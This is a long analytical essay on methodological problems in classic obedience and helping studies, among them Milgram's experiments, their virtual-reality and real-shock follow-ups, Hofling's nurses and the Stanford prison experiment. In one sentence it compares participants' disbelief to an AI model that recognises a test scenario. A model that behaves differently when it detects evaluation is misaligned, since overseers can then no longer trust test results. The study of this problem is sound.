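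They proposed this explanation after seeing the data. *Good Samaritans in experiments* counts 18 significance tests in the paper and sets aside three as true effects. If there were no real effects in the other 15 and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54 per cent. The true figure is uncertain because many of the tests used the same students and related measures, but a surprising correlation among 16 people needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

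### Callousness or a conflict of duties

The instruction to hurry left late students with less time, but they also learned that someone was waiting for them, and the assistant told them to get moving. Stopping therefore meant letting another person down, whereas early students could stop without inconveniencing anyone.

Darley and Batson thought hurry had worked in two ways. Almost all the hurried students later recalled the man as possibly needing help, but some said they had not seen him that way as they passed. Others arrived looking anxious, as if they had decided not to stop and were troubled by it. Darley and Batson thought "conflict, rather than callousness" better explained why these students had not stopped. Students scored 0 on the scale if they failed to notice that he might need help and 1 if they noticed and walked on, but the published averages and helping rates do not show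 how many students received each score.

Philosophers disagree about how much the students owed the experimenter. The book chapter *Moral Character, Moral Behavior* doubts that the obligation could have seemed serious, since the students were volunteers earning a small fee from someone they had just met. Croom (2014), in *Vindicating virtue*, replies that they had promised to be somewhere and that critics would have faulted them whichever duty they neglected. His examples of people who are right not to stop, such as someone catching a flight to see a dying mother, have much more at stake than a recorded talk. A student could also have taken a few seconds to ask the man how he was and still kept the appointment. But Croom is right that walking past does not by itself reveal indifference.

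Batson and other colleagues tested the conflict explanation in 1978 by crossing hurry with the importance of the errand. If hurry makes people callous, it should reduce helping even when the errand hardly matters, but if people are torn between two duties, it should reduce helping mainly when someone is relying on them. Hurry reduced helping mainly when the errand was important, which fits a conflict of duties better than callousness. The result does not rule out that hurried people failed to notice someone needed help, because an important errand may also take up more of their attention.

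## Whether participants believed the harm was real

The students who passed the groaning man in the Good Samaritan study did not know that he was part of the experiment. Milgram's participants had more reason to be suspicious, because the learner appeared to suffer in a psychology laboratory, on an experimenter's orders. Anyone who worked out that the shocks were fake could press all 30 switches without being willing to hurt anybody. The obedience rate includes these participants along with those who believed they were hurting a stranger.

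### Obedience as trust in the experimenter

Orne and Holland made the best-known version of this criticism in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions* (1968). They accepted that Milgram had worked carefully by the usual standards but doubted that his results applied outside the laboratory.

Orne and Holland argued that volunteers know psychologists often disguise the purpose of a study, so they look for clues to what is really going on. Orne, a psychiatrist who studied hypnosis, had written earlier about such clues, called demand characteristics, which also troubled Asch. Orne and Holland thought that when the procedure and the instructions conflict, participants tend to believe the procedure.

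Orne and Holland's next premise is that volunteering involves an unspoken bargain. The participant does what the experimenter asks without demanding reasons, and the experimenter makes sure that no harm results. Orne had once asked people to add up numbers, tear up each finished page and carry on, and they did so for long periods. He and Holland remark that a secretary whose employer demanded this would soon quit.

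Milgram's procedure also contained clues that the learner was safe. The experimenter could have read out the words and pressed the switches himself, so the teacher had no obvious purpose. The study seemed too trivial to justify risking a man's life. Above all, the experimenter stayed calm while the learner screamed, and a responsible scientist would do that only if he knew nobody was in danger.

If this is right, participants take an order to do something that looks dangerous as a sign that it is safe. Continuing then shows trust in the experimenter and is weak evidence of willingness to harm. Orne and Holland compare the participant to a volunteer at a magic show who releases the blade of a guillotine over another volunteer's neck. He may laugh nervously, but he does it because he knows that everything will be all right.

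Orne had evidence that participants can trust experimenters enough to obey orders that seem dangerous. In 1965 he and Frederick Evans ordered people to throw fuming nitric acid at an assistant. Five of six deeply hypnotised people did it, and so did all six who were only pretending to be hypnotised. Participants also obeyed orders to take a coin out of the acid with their bare fingers and to pick up a poisonous snake. They said afterwards that they had never doubted the experimenters' precautions. Orne's colleagues, who were not participants, all refused to do any of these things.

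People who put their own fingers into acid when told to are clearly relying on someone to protect them, so obedience alone does not show that a person is indifferent to harm. But Milgram's participants heard the learner scream and beg to leave, which nobody did in Orne's experiment. They therefore had evidence that the precautions had failed, and Orne and Holland have to assume that they gave more weight to the experimenter's calm.

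The argument can also explain differences between Milgram's conditions. Orne and Holland suggested that good acting is more convincing at close range, so participants next to the learner may have refused more often because his pain seemed more real to them. Similar reasoning applies to several other variants. When participants chose the shocks themselves, no order implied that 450 volts was safe. When two experimenters disagreed, one of them had stopped treating the learner's protests as routine. Fellow teachers who refused to continue gave participants another reason to think the danger was real.

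Condition 22, in which a fellow teacher proposed the shocks, is harder to explain by participants' disbelief. Its awkward staging should have made the harm less believable and so raised obedience, but few participants continued to the maximum shock. Because disbelief can explain so many results after the fact, testing it requires a separate measure of what participants believed.

Orne and Holland thought the heart-condition variant gave the deception away. They found it hard to imagine anyone shocking a man who had complained of chest pain and then gone silent, so they inferred that the obedient participants had not believed he was being hurt. This inference assumes an answer to the question Milgram was testing, whether people would obey an order that seemed likely to kill. Obedience proves disbelief only if we already know that people who believed the harm was real would have refused.

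### Holland's test of suspicion

Records in Milgram's archive show that some participants were suspicious. Brannigan (2013), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, draws on the historian Gina Perry's research to list what they noticed. One participant saw that the learner's cheque was dog-eared, apparently from frequent use. Another secretly lowered the shock and heard the cries get worse. A third asked the learner to tap on the wall and got no reply. Others were convinced enough to be frightened, and one man checked the death notices in the local newspaper in case he had killed the learner.

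For his 1967 dissertation, Holland deliberately varied participants' suspicion. He ran one group in a version of Milgram's procedure. He told a second group that there would be something "fishy" about the experiment and asked them to behave like ordinary participants. He told a third group beforehand that the shocks were only a tenth as strong as the labels claimed. A second experimenter did not know which group each person was in.

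Obedience did not differ significantly among the three groups. People in all of them seemed uncomfortable and severely anxious, and the second experimenter could not tell the groups apart better than chance. When Holland questioned the first group carefully afterwards, three-quarters said they had not really believed the deception.

The anxiety result is more useful because it shows that an observer cannot infer belief from visible distress. The similar obedience rates are less informative. If three-quarters of the first group already doubted the harm was real, Holland's warnings could change the minds of only the remaining quarter. Even if disbelief made a person 40 percentage points more likely to obey, the groups would then differ by only about 10 points, which a small experiment would probably not detect.

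The proportion of participants who report doubts also depends on how hard an interviewer presses them. Orne described a "pact of ignorance" between participants and experimenters. A participant who has seen through the deception may hide this to keep his data usable, and the experimenter, who needs the data, has little reason to probe further. Holland's persistent questions countered this, but they may also have led some people to claim suspicions they had not had at the time.

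### Milgram's questionnaire

Milgram replied to Orne and Holland in 1972 with the results of a questionnaire he had mailed to participants after the experiments ended. It asked how strongly they had believed the learner was getting painful shocks.

| Answer | 368 defiant participants | 290 obedient participants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully believed it | 62.5% | 47.9% | 56.1% |
| Had doubts, but thought he probably was | 22.6% | 25.9% | 24.0% |
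| Was not sure | 6.0% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Had doubts, and thought he probably was not | 7.6% | 16.2% | 11.4% |
| Was certain that he was not | 1.4% | 3.8% | 2.4% |

The first two answers add up to 80.1 per cent, a figure Russell notes Milgram used in his defence. Taken at face value, these answers contradict Holland's finding that most people had not really believed the deception.

Participants' answers call for caution partly because many gave them from memory, months after their session, when they already knew the shocks were fake. Smeulers (2020), in *Milgram Revisited*, quotes Perry's finding that some people were not told the truth for almost a year.

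Participants also had motives to overstate or understate their belief that the shocks were real. Obedient people could excuse themselves by claiming they had never believed it, which is how Milgram explained their doubts. Defiant people could make their refusal look more principled by claiming complete belief. Anyone who wanted to be a useful participant had a reason to hide earlier suspicions.

The question was whether the shocks were painful, not whether they were dangerous, so even an honest answer only partly covers what Orne and Holland wanted to know. A participant could fully believe that the learner was in pain and still trust the experimenter's assurance that the shocks would cause no permanent injury.

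### Two readings of the same answers

In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020), Perry, Brannigan and colleagues reanalysed an unpublished report by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata. For each condition, Murata had compared the shocks given by people who fully believed they were causing pain with those given by the rest. The full believers gave weaker shocks on average in 18 of the 23 conditions. If belief had nothing to do with the shocks, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in a hundred.

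Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims*, quotes Perry as saying that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. The raw percentages differ by less than that, with 62 per cent of the 369 people who said they had fully believed being defiant, compared with 48 per cent of everyone else. Perry was therefore probably comparing odds, which differ more than percentages do.

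In Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, the psychologist Laura Niemi and the philosophers Edouard Machery and John Doris conclude nearly the opposite, that obedient and disobedient participants had very similar levels of belief. This is also a fair description of the questionnaire results, in which 74 per cent of obedient participants and 85 per cent of disobedient ones thought the shocks were at least probably real.

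The two sides disagree mainly about how much a modest difference matters. Of the people who said they had fully believed, 139 (38 per cent) still went to the end, compared with 44 per cent of everyone who answered. So if belief affected obedience and the answers were accurate, convincing every participant would have lowered obedience by only about six percentage points. The true reduction could be smaller, because people who had given every shock may have persuaded themselves afterwards that nobody was hurt, or larger, if many doubters politely claimed to have believed.

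Interviews recorded right after the sessions avoid the long delay. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Hollander and Turowetz listened to 91 of them, 46 with obedient participants. Of the obedient participants, 72 per cent said they continued because the learner had not really been harmed, which was the most common explanation. Just under 60 per cent said they had been following instructions, and about 10 per cent said they were fulfilling a contract.

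These participants had also just done something that called for an excuse. Their explanation is ambiguous too, because "not really harmed" could mean that the shocks were fake or that they hurt without doing damage. On the second reading, participants trusted the experimenter and didn't realize he was deceiving them. This reading still supports Orne and Holland's conclusion, which requires only that participants thought the learner was safe.

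Russell and Gregory argue that Milgram did not need to convince participants completely that the shocks were real. The wall kept them from knowing for certain that the shocks were fake, so anyone who continued on a hunch was risking another man's safety. Some doubters refused to take that risk. In condition 24, one man said he did not believe his friend was getting shocks, and the experimenter replied that he might as well finish, then. The man answered that he couldn't take the chance.

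Suspicion does not excuse every obedient participant, because someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the shocks are real is still taking a risk he shouldn't take. But he is not doing the same thing as someone who is sure they are real, so suspicion changes what the obedience rate measures. Russell concludes that the argument about risk nullifies Orne and Holland's objection, but it does so only for the claim that obedient participants did something wrong. The objection still applies to comparisons between conditions, because some conditions may have left people more doubtful than others.

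### When belief differs between conditions

A difference in belief can look like the effect of another factor, such as where the learner sits. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 per cent of participants who believe he is in pain obey, as do 80 per cent of those who doubt it, wherever he sits. If moving him into the room convinces more participants that his pain is real, overall obedience falls, even though his location has no effect within either group.

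| | Learner next door | Learner in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who believe | 40% | 80% |
| Believers who obey | 30% | 30% |
| Doubters who obey | 80% | 80% |
| All participants who obey | 60% | 40% |

With the learner next door, the overall obedience rate is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 80 = 60 per cent. With the learner in the room, it is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40 per cent. Obedience falls by 20 points, almost as much as it fell between Milgram's conditions 2 and 3, although the rates among believers and among doubters stay the same. Moving the learner lowers obedience in this example because more participants believe the harm is real, so the fall doesn't show that people are less willing to hurt someone they can see. Believability would confound a comparison between two versions of an AI scenario in the same way if the model recognised one version as a test more easily than the other.

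Dropping the doubters from the analysis would not reliably solve the problem. The 40 per cent who believe when the learner is next door are the easiest to convince, while the 80 per cent who believe when he is in the room include many who would have doubted if he were next door. The two groups may differ in other ways that affect obedience, so comparing them loses the matching that made the conditions comparable.

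Milgram's questionnaire gives a rough idea of how large the distortion could have been. Of the 91 people who thought the shocks were probably or certainly fake, 58 (64 per cent) obeyed, compared with 38 per cent of full believers. If these rates held in every condition, even a change from universal disbelief to universal belief would lower obedience by only 26 percentage points. Obedience fell by 35 points as the learner came closer, so belief could explain part of the proximity effect, but probably not all of it. The 26-point limit is approximate, because inaccurate reports of belief would make the effect of belief look smaller than it was.

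In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam and colleagues acknowledge that their regression leaves out whether participants believed the harm was real, and that Milgram described some conditions in his notes as hard for participants to take seriously. Orne wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that every study contains two experiments, the one the investigator intends and the one the subject perceives. A regression on the features Milgram set can describe only the intended experiment.

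### Victims that participants know to be fictional

Researchers can keep participants' beliefs from varying by telling everyone that the harm isn't real. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, put people in a virtual room with a computer-generated woman. She had to learn word pairs, and participants gave her virtual shocks when she made mistakes. As in Milgram's experiment, she complained and demanded to stop. All 34 participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real.

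In Slater's virtual reality version of Milgram's experiment, 23 participants saw and heard the virtual woman receiving the shocks throughout. For the other 11, a curtain hid her after an introduction, and she then communicated only by text. According to the review *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience*, six of the 23 withdrew before the last shock, while everyone in the text group gave every shock. Slater's team also measured heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Participants who saw and heard the woman tended to respond as if the situation were real.

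Many of Slater's participants were upset even though they knew the shocks were fake. Milgram's famous descriptions of sweating and trembling men therefore do not prove that the men believed in the shocks. This weakens a common argument for Milgram, made by Niemi, Machery and Doris, who ask why his participants would have been so upset if they had known the shocks were fake.

The result of the virtual version does not show that Milgram's participants disbelieved. Stress is evidence of belief only to the extent that it is more common among believers than among doubters. If, say, 90 per cent of believers and 60 per cent of doubters trembled, trembling would raise the odds that a participant believed by a factor of only 1.5. The virtual version produced less intense reactions than Milgram's, so extreme distress may still be evidence of belief.

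The comparison between Slater's two groups also counts against Orne and Holland's suggestion that people refuse more often at close range because the suffering becomes more credible. Nobody in the virtual reality study thought the suffering was real, yet only people who could see and hear the woman stopped early. Her presence may have affected them directly, even though they didn't believe she was suffering. But only six people stopped, and if everyone had been equally likely to stop, all six would have been in the larger group, which could see and hear her, about one time in 13.

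Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, looked for concern in people who kept giving shocks. Forty male students read out a cue word and four possible answers to a virtual learner who sat facing them, while 20 control participants read the same lists with no learner present. The researchers measured how loudly each participant spoke the correct answer compared with the other words. The students with a learner emphasised it more than the control participants did, apparently to help him avoid a shock.

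The control group was necessary because the correct word appeared in capital letters, which might make anyone say it louder. But the researchers ran it after the main experiment instead of assigning people to it at random, and its members were on average more than five years older than the main participants. The difference in emphasis could partly reflect this.

Six of the 40 students asked to quit. This figure is not comparable with Milgram's rates, because the experimenter used only the first of Milgram's prods, then asked reluctant students whether they wanted to stop and let them leave at once if they said yes.

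The virtual studies show that people can feel distress about harm they know to be fictional, and can even try to prevent it. A later virtual experiment, *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality*, suggests that people react this way because the scene feels plausible. Participants who felt less physically aroused tended to find the situation less plausible. People who all know that a scene is not real can still find it plausible to different degrees, as they do with films.

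These results don't show how many people would continue if they believed the harm was real. Most of Slater's participants gave every shock, but stopping would have spared nobody any pain. Nor can we assume that people behave worse when the harm is fictional. In *What we say and what we do*, participants could keep more money if they let another person receive shocks. They kept more when the choice seemed real than when it was hypothetical, and the researchers had excluded anyone who expressed disbelief. The choice that seemed real also involved real money, so the conditions differed in temptation as well as in apparent harm.

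For *Shock Treatment*, Haslam and colleagues tried a method between deception and open fiction. Fourteen professional actors developed characters with a director and then, in character, took part in restaged versions of five of Milgram's conditions without knowing what would happen. The maximum shocks they gave correlated strongly with the averages Milgram had found in the corresponding conditions.

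The agreement is striking for such a small group, but its meaning is unclear. An actor may stop because he cannot bear to continue, or because he thinks his character would stop. In the second case, the results show how well actors can imagine what other people would do. Milgram asked non-participants to predict what people would do, and their predictions were poor. But they worked from a description, whereas the actors faced the learner's protests and the experimenter's prods.

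### Harm that is real

Milgram considered removing the deception. In an undated note that Russell quotes, he proposed explaining the experiment to volunteers and then offering them about $100 to receive real shocks of up to 450 volts. He guessed that this would make little or no difference to the results, but he never ran this version.

In 1972 Charles Sheridan and Richard King used a real victim, a puppy. They told 13 male and 13 female students to shock it whenever it failed to tell a flickering light from a steady one. The shocks were real, though weaker than labeled, and the students could see the puppy jump and hear it howl. All 13 women and seven of the 13 men went to the end.

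Those 20 students cannot have thought that the victim was acting. Their obedience shows that people will inflict visible pain on an experimenter's orders, which Milgram could not prove. But they may still have trusted the experimenters not to do the animal lasting damage, so the experiment does not rule out the broader claim that people obey because they trust scientists to set limits. Many people are also willing to do things to an animal that they would refuse to do to a person.

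In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, Caspar (2021) had volunteers give each other real, painful shocks. She recruited 180 people in pairs, who took turns as agent and victim. Each person first helped set a shock level that was painful but bearable. The agent then heard 64 orders to give a shock and 32 orders not to, and could press either of two buttons each time. A live video showed the victim's hand twitch after every shock, which gave the agent direct evidence that the shocks were real.

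Caspar designed the procedure to get more people to disobey, because only 27 of about 800 volunteers had disobeyed her orders in her earlier work with real shocks. Twenty-one of them had done so to spare the other person, and three others had given shocks that she told them not to give.

Such high obedience cannot come from thinking that the shocks were fake, but it still fits Orne and Holland's account, because participants could reasonably, and correctly, trust that nobody would suffer serious harm. The victim had consented, had helped to choose the strength of the shock, and had already swapped places with the agent or soon would. Caspar's results are good evidence about obeying orders to cause mild pain, but not about who would obey an order that seemed likely to kill.

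She was less open about the rest of her procedure than about the harm. In three of the six versions, she gave agents a false reason for the orders, that she was studying muscle activity, and attached electrodes to their fingers to make this convincing. In all six, the orders were recordings with background noise that made them sound like a live intercom. Volunteers knew exactly what the button did, but they could still misjudge what the experiment was about.

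### Nurses who did not know they were in an experiment

Orne and Holland thought obedience research would need experiments that participants did not recognise as experiments. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had published one in 1966. A man calling himself a doctor telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug called Astroten. The label gave the maximum daily dose as 10 milligrams, and hospital rules did not allow such orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the nurses were on their way to give the drug, a harmless placebo, when an observer stopped them.

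The nurses in Hofling's experiment could not have been relying on a laboratory's safeguards. When Hofling described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would refuse, so people again expected far less obedience than the experiment found.

But the nurses may not have thought they were endangering the patient. About half said afterwards that they did not notice the excessive dose, and those who did could assume that the doctor knew what he was doing. Orne and Holland argued that an experimenter's order makes a shock seem safe, and a doctor's order makes a drug seem safe in much the same way. Orne and Holland also observed that patients swallow whatever pills a doctor prescribes, and that society could not function without such trust.

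In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with Valium, a drug that nurses knew well, and again ordered a clearly excessive dose. The caller used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, and the nurses could consult their colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give the drug as ordered.

The fall in obedience from 21 of 22 nurses to 2 of 18 is far too large to be chance. It may mean that nurses obey much less when they understand the danger, as one would expect if Hofling's nurses had simply trusted the order. But the nurses in the second experiment could also talk to colleagues, and Milgram's and Asch's results suggest that other people's support makes refusal easier. Hospitals and nurses' training may also have changed in the 11 years between the two publications. To find out whether knowledge of the danger was responsible, researchers would have to order some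 nurses to administer a familiar drug and others an unfamiliar one in the same hospitals, and let only some of each group consult colleagues.

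## Unreported conditions and departures from the script

Milgram's readers lacked facts they needed to interpret his results. His 1974 book reports 18 of the 23 conditions. It leaves out conditions 9 and 11, in which fellow teachers pressed for more shocks; condition 17, in which the experimenter put a fellow teacher in charge; condition 19, in which the experimenter left recorded instructions; and condition 24, in which the learner was the participant's friend or relative.

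Leaving out five conditions did little to make Milgram's participants look more obedient than they were. In those conditions, 65 of 160 participants (41 per cent) gave every shock, compared with 258 of 580 (44 per cent) in the conditions he included, excluding the two in which the experimenter wanted the shocks to stop. He had also published conditions 9 and 11 in journal articles, and *The Obedience Experiments* remarks that one omitted study of group effects was more about conformity than obedience.

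The omissions matter more for conclusions about particular factors. The book includes condition 22, in which few people obeyed a fellow teacher who had no authority, but omits condition 17, in which most people obeyed one. A reader of the book could easily conclude that people don't obey their peers. Haslam and colleagues call this the standard interpretation and dispute it. Milgram had no obvious motive for hiding condition 17, since it supports his view of authority.

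### Friends and relatives

For condition 24, Milgram asked each participant to bring someone he knew. One became the teacher, and the experimenters secretly told the other what the study was really about and quickly trained him to react to the supposed shocks. Three of the 20 pairs were relatives, including a father and son in which the father was told to shock his son. All three teachers refused to finish.

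Only three of the 20 participants went to the end. In a private note that Perry found, Milgram called this as powerful a demonstration of disobedience as one could find. Obedience was 47.5 percentage points lower than in condition 2 (interval 26 to 69), so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The obvious explanation is affection for the learner, but participants also knew they would have to face him afterwards.

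Milgram never published the result. It became known in 1997, 35 years after the sessions, when François Rochat and Andre Modigliani described it from his papers at Yale. Russell thinks Milgram withheld it because he feared critics such as the psychologist Diana Baumrind, who attacked the ethics of his first published experiment in 1964. Condition 24 would have been harder to defend, because it could have damaged a friendship or a family. Milgram knew of this risk, and after one participant had given every shock, he suggested they tell the friend that the participant had known all along that the shocks were fake.

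The order of events supports Russell's explanation. In an article he wrote in 1962, Milgram mentioned an experiment on personal relationships and promised to describe it elsewhere. Baumrind's attack came two years later, and Milgram then left the experiment out of his book. There is also evidence against the suspicion that he omitted it because the result spoiled his message about how readily people obey. He apparently meant to publish it when he already knew the result, and the book includes several conditions in which as few people obeyed, or fewer. This evidence doesn't prove his motive, and he also dropped four conditions that raised no special ethical problem.

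Because the book omits condition 24, every participant it describes was shocking a man he had just met. None of the ten textbooks that Haslam and colleagues examined mentioned that a bond between teacher and learner reduces obedience. Readers could therefore mistake a finding about strangers for one about victims in general. The book's omissions only partly explain what the textbooks left out. The book omits five conditions, but nine appear in none of the textbooks, so the textbooks also left out at least four that Milgram had reported. One of these was condition 13, which had the highest obedience rate of all.

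### Tuning the first baseline

Milgram also told his readers little about how he arrived at his procedure. According to Russell, he wanted the shocks to be convincing and the first official condition to produce as much obedience as possible. He thought academics would take little notice of an experiment in which most people refused to hurt someone, since everybody expected that result.

Milgram's students ran the first pilot in November 1960, and 60 per cent of participants went to the end. The learner sat behind a translucent screen, and Milgram noticed that some participants looked away from the learner before pressing the next switch. He guessed that more people would continue if they couldn't see the learner at all, so he replaced the screen with a solid wall. The wall was in place for the last pilot, in July 1961, when the learner did not protest and almost everyone went to the end.

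Milgram also added what he later called *binding factors*, features that make it awkward to stop. The payment made people feel they owed the experimenter something, the prods pressured them, and the small steps between switches made each shock barely worse than the one before. *Milgram’s personal archive reveals how he created the ‘strongest obedience situation’* (Jarrett, 2010) reports that Milgram changed the label "LETHAL" on the machine to "XXX", which presumably made the last switches easier to press. He also dropped a pledge to obey, which probably reduced obedience but kept readers from attributing it to a promise.

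This tuning does not invalidate the comparisons between conditions. Condition 7 also used the payment and the small steps, so they cannot explain why obedience fell to 10 per cent when two peers rebelled. Milgram also tested the baseline on new participants. If he had used his most successful pilot instead, its high obedience rate would have been partly luck, and later conditions would have tended to fall below it for that reason alone.

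The tuned baseline cannot show how common obedience is. To estimate that, a researcher would need a representative sample of situations in which people receive harmful orders. Milgram instead searched for a situation in which most people would obey, and by finding one he showed that such situations exist. Edward Jones, who reviewed Milgram's first article for a journal, called the experiment at best a "triumph of social engineering". That fairly describes the 65 per cent figure in that article, which reported only condition 1. It fits the later variations much less well, because they compare situations that Milgram had engineered in mostly the same way.

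### Beyond the four prods

The comparisons depend on the experimenter treating people alike. Milgram wrote that he standardized the experimenter's replies for this reason. In 1995 John Darley, who had run the Good Samaritan experiment with Batson, pointed out that even the transcripts in Milgram's book departed from the script. He concluded that the experimenter saw his job as doing whatever would keep the shocks going.

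One example is the experimenter's visits to the learner in condition 2, which Gibson traced through the recordings. The experimenter, John Williams, checked on the learner for one participant but not for another who made much the same demand. On the evening of 22 August 1961, a participant refused to continue after 120 volts unless Williams asked the learner whether he wanted to go on. Williams was apparently gone for less than a minute before he reported that the learner seemed willing, and the participant resumed. Two hours later, another man said several times that he would continue only if he knew the learner was all right. Williams gave him the scripted prods but did not go to check, and the man quit.

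That night Milgram and Williams agreed that Williams would visit the learner only after the prods had failed, and only if the participant explicitly asked. Williams used the tactic in two later sessions and broke the rule both times, leaving before he had tried the fourth prod and without a direct request. In one of these sessions, the participant gave seven more shocks before he tried to stop again.

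The recordings are audio only, so Gibson had to infer that Williams had left the room from silences, the sound of a door and Williams's own words. In *Developing psychology’s archival sensibilities*, Gibson warns against treating the archive as a source of unvarnished truth about the experiments. This inference is safe, however, because the recorded conversation between Milgram and Williams confirms that the tactic existed.

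Gibson later identified five further prods that Milgram never published. Perry, who according to Brannigan listened to 140 of the recordings, found that the experimenter drifted further from the script over the months. In the early conditions, he was careful to stop after the fourth prod. By condition 20, whose participants were women, he was far more persistent and told one participant 26 times to continue.

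Extra prods would not bias the comparison if the experimenter used them equally in both conditions. But if he pressed the women harder than the men in condition 5, the identical rates of 65 per cent are not good evidence that women and men obeyed equally. Each woman who continued to the end only because of pressure beyond the published script added 2.5 percentage points to the women's rate. Nobody knows how many such women there were, but six would have been enough to raise the rate from 50 to 65 per cent.

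Condition 24 was run last, when the experimenter was apparently pressing participants hardest, so the growing pressure cannot explain why so few of them obeyed.

Russell defends the experiments because other researchers have repeated the basic procedure and usually found high obedience too. Gibson considers perfect standardization more of an aspiration than something an experimenter can achieve when people argue with him. Both points support the claim that many people obey in this kind of situation. They give weaker support to comparisons between conditions, such as the one between men and women, because these can be misleading if the experimenter persists longer in one condition than in the other.

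### Participants who broke the rules

Participants had their own script, which required them, for each shock, to read out the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. The experimenter had them practise this cycle, told them to follow it exactly, and left printed instructions on the desk. In *From Legitimate to Illegitimate Violence* (*Political Psychology*, 2026), David Kaposi and David Sumeghy examined whether participants followed the script.

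Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* that Kaposi and Sumeghy analyzed 136 recorded sessions from the four conditions closest to the standard procedure, after excluding sessions with missing data or technical irregularities. They checked every shock for violations of the five steps. An *omission* was a step the participant skipped, such as announcing the voltage. A *commission* was a step he carried out in a way that defeated its purpose, such as reading the next question while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it. For participants who eventually refused, Kaposi and Sumeghy counted only the part of the session in which the participant was still giving shocks.

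The table combines Petrova's figures with those that Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, takes from the same article.

| | Obedient participants | Disobedient participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of shock sequences with a violation | 48.4% | 30.6% |
| Protest sequences in which they read over the learner | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| Participants with no violations at all | 0 | 7 |

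Violations of the instructions were rare while the learner was quiet and rose sharply when he began to protest. They stayed frequent after he fell silent, even though he was no longer interrupting. Obedient participants always pressed the shock switch, but the participants Milgram called disobedient had followed the instructions as a whole more closely until they refused to continue.

Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the scientific study collapsed during these sessions. Participants had agreed to a memory test in which the shocks had a purpose. Once they were talking over the learner, there was no test left, and the shocks became what Kaposi and Sumeghy call illegitimate violence. The experimenter rarely corrected anyone. They suggest that his silence signalled that only the shocks mattered, and may have worked as a form of coercion. Kaposi had already argued in *‘Please continue’* that participants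 were vulnerable to the experimenter's mildest remarks, and that they quit as soon as they found him rude.

A more modest reading is that people under stress hurry and make mistakes. Someone who reads over the screams may be trying to block them out or finish the session sooner, and may still believe that he is helping science. The script could also explain the experimenter's silence, since Milgram wrote replies for people who hesitated to give a shock but none for people who forgot to announce one. Kaposi and Sumeghy acknowledge that recordings cannot show why participants broke the rules.

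Obedient participants spent longer in the part of the session where everyone made more mistakes. Unless the averages allow for this, part of the gap between 48.4 and 30.6 per cent may merely reflect when people stopped. Suppose all participants break a rule in 10 per cent of the first nine sequences and 60 per cent of the later ones. Someone who gives all 30 shocks then has a violation rate of 45 per cent, while someone who quits after the tenth has a rate of 15 per cent, although both are equally careful at every stage.

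The figures for reading over the learner are more convincing. Robbins reports that obedient participants read over him more often than disobedient ones at each of his protests, so the difference does not depend on how long each group stayed. This suggests that people who let the learner finish were more likely to refuse eventually. Listening may have led them to refuse, or people who cared more about him may have been more inclined to do both.

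Researchers could test the claim about silence by having the experimenter correct every violation in a randomly chosen half of the sessions and say nothing in the others. A difference in obedience would show whether his silence mattered. But corrections would also slow participants down and make them wait for the learner's protests to end, so the researchers would need to separate those effects from the effect of the experimenter's apparent indifference.

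### Coaching in the Stanford prison experiment

Departures from a published procedure weaken a study more when it has only one condition. In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. Some of the guards humiliated the prisoners, and Zimbardo stopped the planned two-week study after six days. He concluded that the prison situation had produced the cruelty, and said that the guards had been largely free to decide how to run the prison.

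The French researcher Thibault Le Texier went through the archive and interviewed former participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that the staff had told the guards what results they hoped for and had supplied many of the rules. Several of these rules came from a mock prison that a student, David Jaffe, had run a few months earlier. Jaffe, who played the warden in Zimbardo's experiment, urged one reluctant guard to be tougher and told him this would help prison reform. Guards also thought they were helping to run the experiment and did not realise they were also being studied.

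Zimbardo replied that the staff had asked guards to be firm, as a real prison would, but had forbidden physical violence and never told anyone to be cruel. He added that the guard whom Jaffe had urged to be tougher remained mild, while others invented humiliations that nobody had suggested. If so, the coaching does not explain everything the guards did. But it still undermines Zimbardo's conclusion, because the staff's encouragement may have persuaded guards that the study needed harsh treatment. Random assignment does not solve this problem, since every guard received the coaching. To separate the effect of the coaching from the effect of the guard role, Zimbardo would have needed a second prison in which the staff left the guards alone.

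## Agentic state and engaged followership as explanations of the same results

Milgram's participants may have continued because they believed in the experiment's purpose, which they were told was to help scientists understand learning. This explanation is called engaged followership. Jaffe made a similar appeal in the Stanford experiment when he told a reluctant guard that being tougher would help prison reform. Milgram preferred to explain obedience by an "agentic state", in which people under authority stop feeling responsible for what they do. The two explanations fit most of the same results, though they describe obedient people very differently.

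### What each theory claims

In his early articles Milgram offered several explanations. According to Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, he settled on the *agentic state* in his 1974 book, about a decade later. He thought that people function in one of two states. In the autonomous state, a person directs his own actions and feels responsible for them. When he accepts someone as a legitimate authority, he can shift into the agentic state, in which he sees himself as "an instrument carrying out the wishes of others" and no longer feels responsible for what he does. He may still be upset by the victim's suffering. Milgram called this discomfort *strain* and thought that people disobey when it becomes too great.

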